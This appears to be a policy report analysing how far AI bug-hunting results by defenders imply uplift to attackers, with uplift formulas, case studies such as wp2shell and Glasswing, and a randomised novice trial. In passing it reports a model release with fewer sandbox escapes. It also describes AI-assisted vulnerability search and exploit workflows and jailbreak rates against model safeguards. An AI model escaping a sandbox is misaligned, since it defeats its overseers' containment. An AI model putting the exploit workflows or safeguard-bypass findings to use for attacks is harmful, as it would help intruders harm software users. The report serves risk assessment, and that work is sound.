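# What AI bug-hunting by defenders shows about help to attackers

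## Capability, uplift and the gap between them

Every large program contains mistakes, and a few let an outsider read private files or take over a machine. Finding them used to take rare skill, but AI systems now find them in bulk. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described thousands of previously unknown flaws that a single AI model had found within weeks. Most such results come from defenders, meaning AI developers, security firms and software maintainers who look for flaws in order to fix them. Judging what these results show about attackers requires distinguishing capability, which is what the AI can do, from uplift, which is how much it adds to what attackers could already do.

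Frontier capability is what the strongest AI systems can do under the best conditions their developers or partners can arrange. Attacker uplift is how much better a given kind of attacker does with AI than with the tools already available. A very capable system may give a particular attacker almost no uplift, because the attacker can't get access to it or already had something nearly as good. But a mediocre chatbot that writes fluent English can give real uplift to a scammer who isn't fluent.

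### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Harbour is an invented program that 10,000 companies use to share files and three volunteers maintain. Every page requires a password except one old, forgotten page, where anyone can download the company's files. The missing password check is a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that someone can use to break security. A short script that visits the page and copies the files is an *exploit*.

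A security firm examines Harbour with an AI model. The model only produces text, so the firm builds a *scaffold* around it, software that gives the model the code one file at a time, lets it run a test copy of Harbour, and passes each suspected flaw to a second copy of the model for checking. The system writes 60 reports overnight. Two engineers then spend a week on *triage*, working out which flaws are real and how serious they are. They throw out 45 reports and mark 14 as trivial. The remaining report describes the missing password check.

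The flaw is now a *zero-day*, which means that Harbour's makers have no fix because they do not yet know of it. The engineers follow *coordinated disclosure*, telling the volunteers privately and withholding the details until a fix exists. (Some finders meanwhile publish a cryptographic hash of the details, which keeps them secret but lets the finders prove later what they knew. Anthropic did this for many of its model's finds.) Three weeks later the volunteers release a *patch*, a new version that includes the check, and the flaw gets a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

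The flaw is now an *n-day*, a vulnerability that is public and usually has a patch, but that many systems still have. The glossary to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a 2025 assessment from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates this change to when the vendor issues a fix. Suppose that 4,000 of the companies still run the old version a month later. A thief compares the two versions, sees which check the volunteers added, writes the script and empties 300 companies' folders. Once investigators have evidence of such attacks, the flaw counts as a *known exploited vulnerability*, or KEV. The thief did not discover the flaw and may not have used AI.

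### Uplift as a difference

For an attacker of kind A attempting a task T, uplift is a subtraction:

> Uplift(A, T) = P(A succeeds at T with the AI system) − P(A succeeds at T with existing tools)

The second term is the *baseline*, and no uplift claim means anything without one. The subtraction gives an answer in percentage points. Dividing the first term by the second gives a ratio, and for attackers who would succeed anyway the more useful figure may be the time or money saved. The choice matters more than it might seem. Here are invented figures for one task, stealing files from a company that runs unpatched Harbour:

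| Attacker | Success with existing tools | Success with AI | Gain in points | Ratio | Time taken when successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 | 20 days, down to 10 |
| Criminal group | 60% | 75% | 15 | 1.25 | 6 days, down to 4 |
| State | 98% | 98% | 0 | 1 | 5 days, down to 1 |

The criminal group gains most in percentage points, the beginner gains most as a ratio, and the state gains most in speed. All three statements are true of the same table, so a headline about "five times" the success should also give the starting rate. Ratios can be very large when the baseline is tiny, and they are undefined when it is zero. Completion times can mislead because they cover only those who succeed, and with AI that group includes people who would otherwise have given up. Real studies report uplift in more than one of these forms. *Investigating the potential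 use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, reports that novices gained 18 percentage points on the easiest challenge, with a speed-up of 2.2 times, though most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant.

Uplift also varies by task. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, tabulates the expected gains by type of attacker and stage of attack. The agency expected less-skilled criminals to get significant uplift, "from low base", in phishing and other trickery, but none in lateral movement, which is spreading from one machine to others on the same network. It expected these criminals to gain moderately in malware and exploits, and organised crime groups to gain minimally. Those forecasts were about much weaker AI and the individual cells are out of date,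 but a single figure for "AI uplift in hacking" would still be meaningless.

Most of the confusion comes from the choice of baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who use AI with attackers who have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest of the team's test problems. That baseline is sensible for estimating what AI as a whole adds, but wrong for estimating what a new model adds, because attackers already have older models. If Harbour's beginner could reach 9% with an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run without the developer's controls), the new system accounts for one percentage point of the increase, and older tools account for the other seven.

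Before AI, beginners could already carry out attacks by running other people's code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes "script kiddies" who could not exploit even known vulnerabilities without scripts prepared by more skilled programmers. An AI that writes exploits gives beginners little extra help with a flaw if a ready-made exploit is already circulating, but it may provide nearly all of their ability to exploit a flaw that has none.

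AI developers' safety rules are inconsistent in how they treat the baseline for measuring uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets its cyber threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, for someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. This threshold specifies the attacker, the task and the baseline, but not how much uplift counts as material.

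Success per attempt is only one of the things that AI can change. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

> expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it. Suppose that AI leaves P at 10% but lets a thief try 50 companies a week where 5 was the limit before. Uplift against any single company is zero, yet expected harm has risen tenfold. Murray and colleagues keep the effects apart by name: efficacy uplift for a better chance of success, volume uplift for more attacks, target uplift for the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. The subtraction can handle volume too, provided T is chosen to suit. If T is "break into at least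 one company this week", and the attempts are independent, the thief's chance goes from 41% to over 99%.

### What attackers already have

This report sorts attackers into low-skilled individuals, organised criminal groups and states. A low-skilled attacker here means someone who could not find a new vulnerability or write an exploit unaided. For resources, the handiest yardstick comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which grades hacking operations in five steps. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the scale:

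| Level of operation | People | Time | Budget | Already in hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| 2. Lone professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
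| 4. Leading state agency, standard operation | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| 5. Top state, top priority | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

RAND designed the scale for people defending AI companies against theft, and its levels match this report's three kinds of attacker only loosely. Level 1 includes both hobbyists and experienced hackers who launch attacks at random, and some of its amateurs know more than this report's low-skilled attacker. The lone professional of level 2 falls between the beginner and the gang. Level 3 includes disgruntled employees, who have far less money than a syndicate but already have inside access.

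Uplift also depends heavily on the attack capabilities an attacker already has, which money and headcount don't capture. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), notes that states routinely develop attack capabilities, maintain them and use them many times. If a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000, to use RAND's illustration, a state that already has one will spend less than that on its next break-in. The sums behind such stockpiles are large. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. One more zero-day helps an attacker who has many much less than an attacker who has none, unless it opens a target that the others do not. States are therefore more likely to gain speed, the ability to run more operations at once, or access to the hardest targets.

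Criminal groups have professionals and infrastructure but must watch costs. They also supply tools to less skilled attackers. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools "as a service" to novices. A beginner's "existing tools" therefore include whatever is for rent, and uplift to a gang can later extend to its customers.

### From a defender's result to a claim about attackers

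A defender's result is that a particular team, using a particular system, found particular flaws in particular software. An uplift claim is that attackers of some kind, with the tools they can get, succeed at some task more often than they otherwise would. The two differ in nearly every term. In the Harbour story, the firm had a scaffold, a model and two engineers who could tell one good report from 59 useless ones, while the beginner has only a laptop. The firm's task ended when it proved the flaw, but the thief must still find companies that run Harbour, get the files out and avoid arrest. The firm also didn't measure how its own engineers, or a thief, would have done without the model. Perhaps any competent auditor would have spotted the forgotten page in an afternoon.

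Finding flaws is also only one way to get into a system. Anterola and colleagues treat initial access as a choice of routes, so if phishing works with probability p and exploiting a vulnerability works with probability v, an attacker who can try both gets in with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − v). Suppose phishing works 60% of the time and AI raises the success rate of exploiting a vulnerability from 10% to 50%. The chance of getting in then rises from 64% to 80%. A fivefold improvement in the skill that the defender demonstrated makes the attacker only 1.25 times as likely to get in, and every later stage of the attack still has to succeed. If the company's staff never fell for phishing, the chance of getting in would rise the full fivefold, from 10% to 50%.

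In the policy versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, Google DeepMind and OpenAI define their cyber thresholds differently. DeepMind's depends on added harm relative to a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, with no comparison specified. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing DeepMind's.

An experiment in another field found a gap between what a model can teach and how much it helps. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some with ordinary web search. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, and the model passed the study's bar for expert-level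 teaching in all four. Only the radiological plans improved enough over web search to count as material uplift. Defenders against hacking have more reason to worry, because an AI agent can do much of the work itself, while a model can only advise on building a weapon and a person must then do the work. The user's lack of skill therefore protects the victim less in hacking.

People who read defenders' results tend to start from one of two intuitions. The first is that the same tool serves both sides. The work is identical until the finder either reports the flaw to the maintainers or turns to a victim, and defenders often build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. On this view, a defender's result directly measures the first half of an attacker's job. Anthropic argues that the capabilities that make models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for repair, and NCSC New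 Zealand warns in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that malicious actors will also use the newly found flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the British NCSC goes further and holds that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

The other intuition is that attackers lack the resources that made AI bug-hunting work for defenders. The developer may not release its strongest model to the public, the experts who triaged the findings work for the defender, and the computing costs money. The NCSC took a similar view in 2025. It judged that in the near term only highly capable states had the investment, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations, and that everyone else would adapt commercial and open-source models.

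In late 2026, the UK's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attackers had therefore found useful AI without waiting for the most advanced models. Yet none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools instead made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and easier to carry out at scale. This evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it is a weaker guide to what states can do, since RAND notes that their intrusions mostly go undetected for years.

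People disagree about whether a defender's success comes mostly from the model or from the scaffold and the experts. If it comes mostly from the scaffold and the experts, attackers can match it only as fast as they can hire and build, which is slow. If the model contributes most, attackers are behind only until they get a comparable one, which can take months. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that publicly available agents had solved a set of hacking challenges in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total. Nearly everyone who had tried the harder challenges with the chatbots of 2025 had failed.

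## What produced the result, and which parts an attacker can obtain

An announcement that AI has found a flaw usually names the model and the flaw. The find also took computing, code, tools and people, and an attacker may have most of these or hardly any. Nine questions bring them out:

1. Which model did the finders use, and who else may use it?
2. Were its safeguards (the refusals, monitoring and access rules meant to stop misuse) on or off?
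3. What scaffold did the model run in, and can anyone download it?
4. How much did the computing cost, counting the runs that found nothing?
5. Did the model have the source code, which programmers write and can read, or only the compiled program that customers receive?
6. Who chose the target, and why that one?
7. What did people do between the first prompt and the final report?
8. Who checked the findings, and how many did they throw out?
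9. Did anybody build a working exploit?

Some of the answers describe things that anybody can download or buy. Others describe skill or permission, which are harder to come by.

### Three searches side by side

In 2024 Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, worked with Google DeepMind on an AI agent called Big Sleep. The agent found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such an error in widely used software.

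Project Glasswing followed in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

In July 2026 a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to break into WordPress, the software behind an estimated 500 million websites. The researcher called the flaw wp2shell and described the search in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). (RCE is remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on somebody else's machine.)

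| | Big Sleep | Glasswing's open-source scan | wp2shell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and access | Gemini 1.5 Pro, run by its developer | Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on a $200 subscription |
| Scaffold | Debugger and code browser built by experts | Ordinary coding agent, one-paragraph prompt, second agent to check | Up to four agents at once, with an adapted public prompt |
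| Computing | Not published | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs on one target | About $25, just over ten hours |
| Source code | Yes, with recent changes | Yes | Yes, without the change history |
| Target | SQLite | More than 1,000 projects | WordPress in its default state |
| Human steering | Team picked out code changes as leads | Almost none after the first prompt | Researcher set the goal, tested the first find, asked for more |
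| Triage | Program crashed on a test input | Outside security firms | Researcher tried it on a fresh installation |
| Exploit | No | For some flaws | Yes, full control of the site |

Safeguards stopped none of this work, though only the wp2shell researcher was an outside customer.

Big Sleep had a good deal of help from its team. Attackers often look for variants of flaws that have already been fixed, and the team had the agent do the same. It collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand and asked the agent to look for related mistakes. It also supplied a test version with extra internal checks, which turned the error into a visible crash. Unusually, the team then tried to find the same flaw with an existing tool, a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The fuzzer had still missed it after 150 hours of processor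 time. Even so, the team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as good as the AI at finding flaws. The result therefore demonstrated a new capability but not much uplift. No attacker could have used this flaw, because SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

The cost of finding a bug with AI is easy to understate. Mythos Preview found its most serious bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost under $50. That run was one of a thousand, which together cost up to $20,000 and also produced several dozen lesser findings. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody knew which run would succeed.

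The $25 figure for wp2shell is similar. It is half of one week's allowance on a $200 subscription, and it leaves out the researcher's time and any earlier failed searches. The expected computing cost of one success is the cost of a search divided by the chance that it works. If one search in 20 worked, finding such a flaw would cost $500 and take about ten weeks on a single subscription. Brokers reportedly pay $500,000 for one, so the computing would cost more than the flaw sells for only if fewer than one search in 20,000 succeeded. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to stop a criminal from searching software this valuable.

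The value of the researcher's skill is harder to estimate. The researcher started with a prompt that OpenAI had published after its model solved a math problem, then added lessons from experience. The prompt required an attack that would work on a typical installation for someone without an account, because models sometimes "cheat" by assuming convenient conditions. It also required the agents to read the underlying software's code instead of looking up how it behaves.

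The researcher did not quite believe the model's report that an outsider could read the site's database, so they set up a fresh WordPress site and told the model to steal the administrator's email address. It did so within minutes. The researcher then asked whether the flaw could give an attacker full control. The model took about four hours to produce the rest of the exploit, and the researcher spent the next day working out what it had done.

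Anyone can now copy much of that skill from a published prompt, but a beginner would lack the judgment about what to search and for how long, which the researcher thinks AI still handles poorly. The researcher is certain that no human could have found and finished the exploit in ten hours unaided, though a good team might have done it in a month. Two other security firms had independently rebuilt the exploit before the researcher published the details, and other demonstration code then appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

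Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model probably explains much of the increase, but the team had gained practice from its first AI-assisted search. Mozilla's engineers also know the code, which helps them recognise real flaws. The total is the number of vulnerabilities fixed, which doesn't show how many an attacker could have used.

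Carlini and colleagues measured exploit writing separately from bug finding, starting with flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Because the flaws and the task stayed the same, the model accounts for most of the difference. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which is the engine on its own, so they did not have to get past the browser's other defences.

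### From 23,019 findings to 3,900

By 22 May 2026 Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 flaws in open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 of those to be real (90.6%) and 1,094 to be both real and of high or critical severity (62.4%). Anthropic then applied the lower percentage to all 6,202:

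> 6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

This is the source of its statement that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports are as good as the checked ones, but they may be worse. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic sends its most severe findings to professional reviewers, and if the reviewers also checked the most severe reports first, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If half of the rest were confirmed, the total would be about 3,300. In an earlier sample, from April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. A projection from that figure would have predicted far more serious flaws than the later checks support.

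Even a perfect count would not measure what an attacker could do. A severity rating describes the damage a flaw might allow, and some serious flaws are very hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including many that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of these remotely, because the kernel has further layers of defence. It succeeded with attacks that start from an ordinary user's account on the same machine, so an attacker would already need access to it.

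The count also has no baseline, so it does not show how many of the 3,900 could be found only with Mythos Preview. An attacker without access to the model gains nothing from a flaw on Anthropic's private list unless they find it independently.

### Smaller models and the right piece of code

Few attackers could have used Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, so several people tried to repeat its finds with models that anyone can get. Fort published one such test, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days. Fort's company, AISLE, runs its own AI bug-hunting system and has an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic has an interest in showing that the model matters more.

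Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the single function containing the best-known flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, another operating system. He told them that the function handles data from the network and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). Their results differed on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. One small open-weight model reconstructed the whole chain of mistakes in a single reply, while another, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, declared the code robust.

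A reader named Chase Brower then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model reported a vulnerability there too. Fort tested six models on both versions, three times each. All six flagged the flawed version every time, but three also flagged the repaired version every time, and only one never flagged the repaired version. Warnings from those three models therefore could not show whether this function was flawed.

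Pointing a model at the right code is therefore a large part of the help. For example, if a program has 10,000 functions and one has a serious flaw, a model that always flags the flawed function but also flags 30% of the sound ones will raise about 3,000 false alarms. Someone who tests the model only on the flawed function will see a perfect score. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection and adds that the models had hints about what kinds of mistakes to look for.

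Fort acknowledges that the test did not cover discovery from start to finish, but argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search. AISLE then built one, nano-analyzer, which scans a whole codebase with no hint about where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that nano-analyzer detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with the 11-cent model, and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

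An outsider, clearbluejar, had more trouble repeating this. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to miss the flaw, but a second run made that less certain. Unreliable detection matters less to someone who can repeat the search. If a model finds a flaw in one run out of five, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once, though they also produce ten runs' worth of false alarms.

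Other replications used stronger models than Fort's. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes one by Vidoc Security, which combined two commercial models with a free coding agent. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reports using both commercial and open-weight models to reproduce such finds and discover new zero-days. The researcher credits much of the success to a workflow they built for the purpose.

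A stronger model seems to partly make up for a simpler scaffold, and the reverse. In Anthropic's simple scaffold, the coding agent ranked a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and separate copies of the model then examined them in that order. Weaker models need a scaffold that does more of the work. Most beginners couldn't build an elaborate one alone, but a scaffold is software, so one skilled person can write it for everybody. AISLE has published nano-analyzer for anyone to download, while Anthropic offers its own tools only to the security teams of customers who qualify.

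### Exploits and the open-weight lag

Cheap models came close to Mythos Preview at spotting flaws well before any could match it at exploiting them. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws, gives credit for each step towards a working exploit. The last step is running code of the attacker's choice. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached that step on 21 of the flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard had reached it, on two flaws and with a proprietary scaffold.

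In July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored the open-weight model Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the previous month's best open-weight model. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not reach the last step on any flaw, so its score came entirely from unfinished exploits. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached the last step on an average of 20 flaws.

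Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some early comparisons missed this gap because they used tests on which several models already scored near the maximum. Rankings still depend on the test. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It came behind the same two models on ExploitBench. Safeguards complicate such rankings because a model that refuses a task scores no better than one that fails it.

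Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights (the downloadable parameters) because of the risk, but the model was out by late September. In Anthropic's study of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, wrote that comparable models had now arrived.

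GLM-5.3 was announced about four months after Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found lags of four and five months for two earlier open-weight models on its cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that these lags did not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's sudden jump. GLM-5.3 suggests that the jump did little to lengthen the lag. If this pattern holds, attackers may be able to download an open-weight model with a restricted model's abilities within about half a year.

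ExploitBench supplies the flaw, much as Fort's first test did, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one. Its scores are most relevant to attackers who exploit n-days, because they can already learn where to look from the public record.

### When the source code is missing

For open-source programs such as WordPress, attackers can read the same code as defenders, but they may not have access to private code. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. An outsider with neither the source code nor the compiled program could not repeat that search, and would have to probe the running systems instead. XBOW, a security company that had early access to the model, reports that it was much better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the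 source code (Ziegler, 2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*).

Most commercial software falls between these cases, because customers receive a compiled program that is very hard for people to read. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from such programs, search it for flaws, and check them against the original program. The model found flaws and exploits in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that could crash servers remotely and others that gave full control of a smartphone. These results show that keeping source code secret no longer offers much protection against someone with a model this strong, but the account gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how much harder the search becomes without the source.

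### False alarms matter less to a thief

Checking the findings took up much of the effort in Project Glasswing. A reviewer had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for unvetted findings, and Anthropic sent them 1,129.

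An attacker owes nobody an accurate report. If an attacker has k possible flaws, and each has an independent chance p of being real and usable, the chance that at least one works is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker has 100 candidate bugs and each has a 2% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 87%. A maintainer who received the same list would waste time on about 98 bad reports. The 90.6% accuracy in the Glasswing figures therefore matters much more to maintainers than to attackers.

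The attacker can also test candidate bugs in private by installing the same software and trying them. For memory errors, a tool called Address Sanitizer detects forbidden memory access without an expert's help. Anthropic used it to check Opus 4.6's finds and sent 112 bugs to Firefox, all of which proved real. The wp2shell researcher needed no special tool, because the administrator's email address would appear on the screen if the attack worked.

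A low-skilled attacker, however, may be unable to tell a usable flaw from a useless one. A flaw that crashes a program does not necessarily let an attacker break in. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, but Anthropic thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Many other flaws, including missing password checks like the one in Harbour, cause no crash, so Address Sanitizer cannot confirm them. A model's exploit may also work on a test machine only because of a setting that no real victim uses. The wp2shell researcher knew to guard against this, but a beginner might discover it only when the attack failed, and by then the attempt may have alerted the victim. Anthropic notes that an attacker may get only one attempt with an exploit, which makes reliable exploits more valuable.

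The experience of Anthropic's staff is some evidence against this objection. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely, left it running overnight, and woke to a complete, working exploit that the model had tested for them. But these were professional engineers at the company that built the model, and the account gives no failure rate for such attempts.

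The need for triage therefore does little to stop a skilled attacker. It hinders a beginner less when anyone can see whether the attack worked, as with "Take over this fresh copy of WordPress", than when judging the result takes skill, as with "find something serious in this code". Even then, one working flaw is enough only for a thief who doesn't care who the victim is, because someone after a particular company needs a flaw in software that the company runs.

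### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

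Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at discovering vulnerabilities. The underlying ability is present in Fable 5.2 as well, but an attacker with an ordinary subscription has to get past the safeguards to use it. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let b be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and suppose that an attacker who fails falls back on existing tools. Then

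> uplift = b × (success without safeguards − success with existing tools)

Suppose an attacker would succeed 60% of the time with unrestricted access to a frontier model and 20% of the time with existing tools. Unrestricted access gives an uplift of 40 percentage points. If the attacker gets past the model's safeguards only one time in 20, the uplift falls to two points. If a new open-weight model raises success with existing tools to 55%, the attacker becomes far more dangerous, but even unrestricted access to the frontier model adds only five points.

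Estimates of b depend on who does the testing and how hard they try. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of the safeguarded Claude models they tested. In that study, Anthropic was testing a competitor's product alongside its own. Attackers can also use more sophisticated techniques, pose as an eligible organisation, or buy resold access.

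With open-weight models, b may be close to 1 for anyone who can run the model on their own or rented machines. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found that its built-in safeguards let it help build exploits. CAISI also noted that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts.

### Results with no published method

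On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The labs found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public.

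Most of the nine questions have no public answer here. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outsiders cannot use the models and that the labs will not publish their methods. The announcement is strong evidence of frontier capability, but for now it gives attackers neither the models nor the methods.

They do learn from it that there is something to find, which has some value because it gives a team more reason to keep looking after its early attempts fail. The wp2shell prompt likewise told the model at the outset that WordPress contained a vulnerability. The labs also note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

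When a widely used encryption method has a mathematical weakness, no single patch can fix it, so organisations have to replace the method throughout their systems. In this case, the replacements are newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the old methods in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Until other organisations do the same, anyone who rediscovers the weaknesses may still find systems that depend on the old methods.

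## Evidence on low-skilled attackers

The most direct way to measure uplift is to set unskilled people a hacking task, give AI to a random half of them, and compare the two halves. In a RAND study for AISI, run between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly split 157 people evenly between a group with AI and a control group without it. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in other respects.

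The participants attempted capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system and proves it by retrieving hidden text, the flag. RAND arranged the challenges in three attack chains, each leading from the first steps to a complete attack. The challenges involved working with networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. The AI group used chatbots based on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

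Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The 18-point gain cited earlier was in the share of novices who finished the easiest chain. Among more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, the gain was only 5 points. Among participants who finished a challenge, AI made novices 2.2 times as fast and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Few of these differences were statistically significant.

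### What 157 people can show

A difference that isn't statistically significant is one that chance could plausibly have produced. The AI may still have helped. Here is an example with invented counts, chosen to be close to RAND's result. Suppose that 15 of 40 novices finished the easiest chain with AI and 8 of 40 finished without it. The gain is 17.5 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

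> 17.5 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.375 × 0.625 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 17.5 ± 19.5

The interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 37, so the results are consistent with the AI having no effect or nearly tripling the novices' success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 38%, a trial would need about 96 novices in each group, more than RAND had altogether.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. With 40 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 13-point gap would be nearly 30 points. RAND calls its evidence that novices gained more "limited", which seems right.

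When almost nobody in either group completes the harder chains, the trial can rule out a large benefit from AI but not a small one. If none of 40 novices with AI had finished, their true success rate could still have been as high as 7%. At that rate, 10,000 novices who each tried once would carry out 700 successful attacks.

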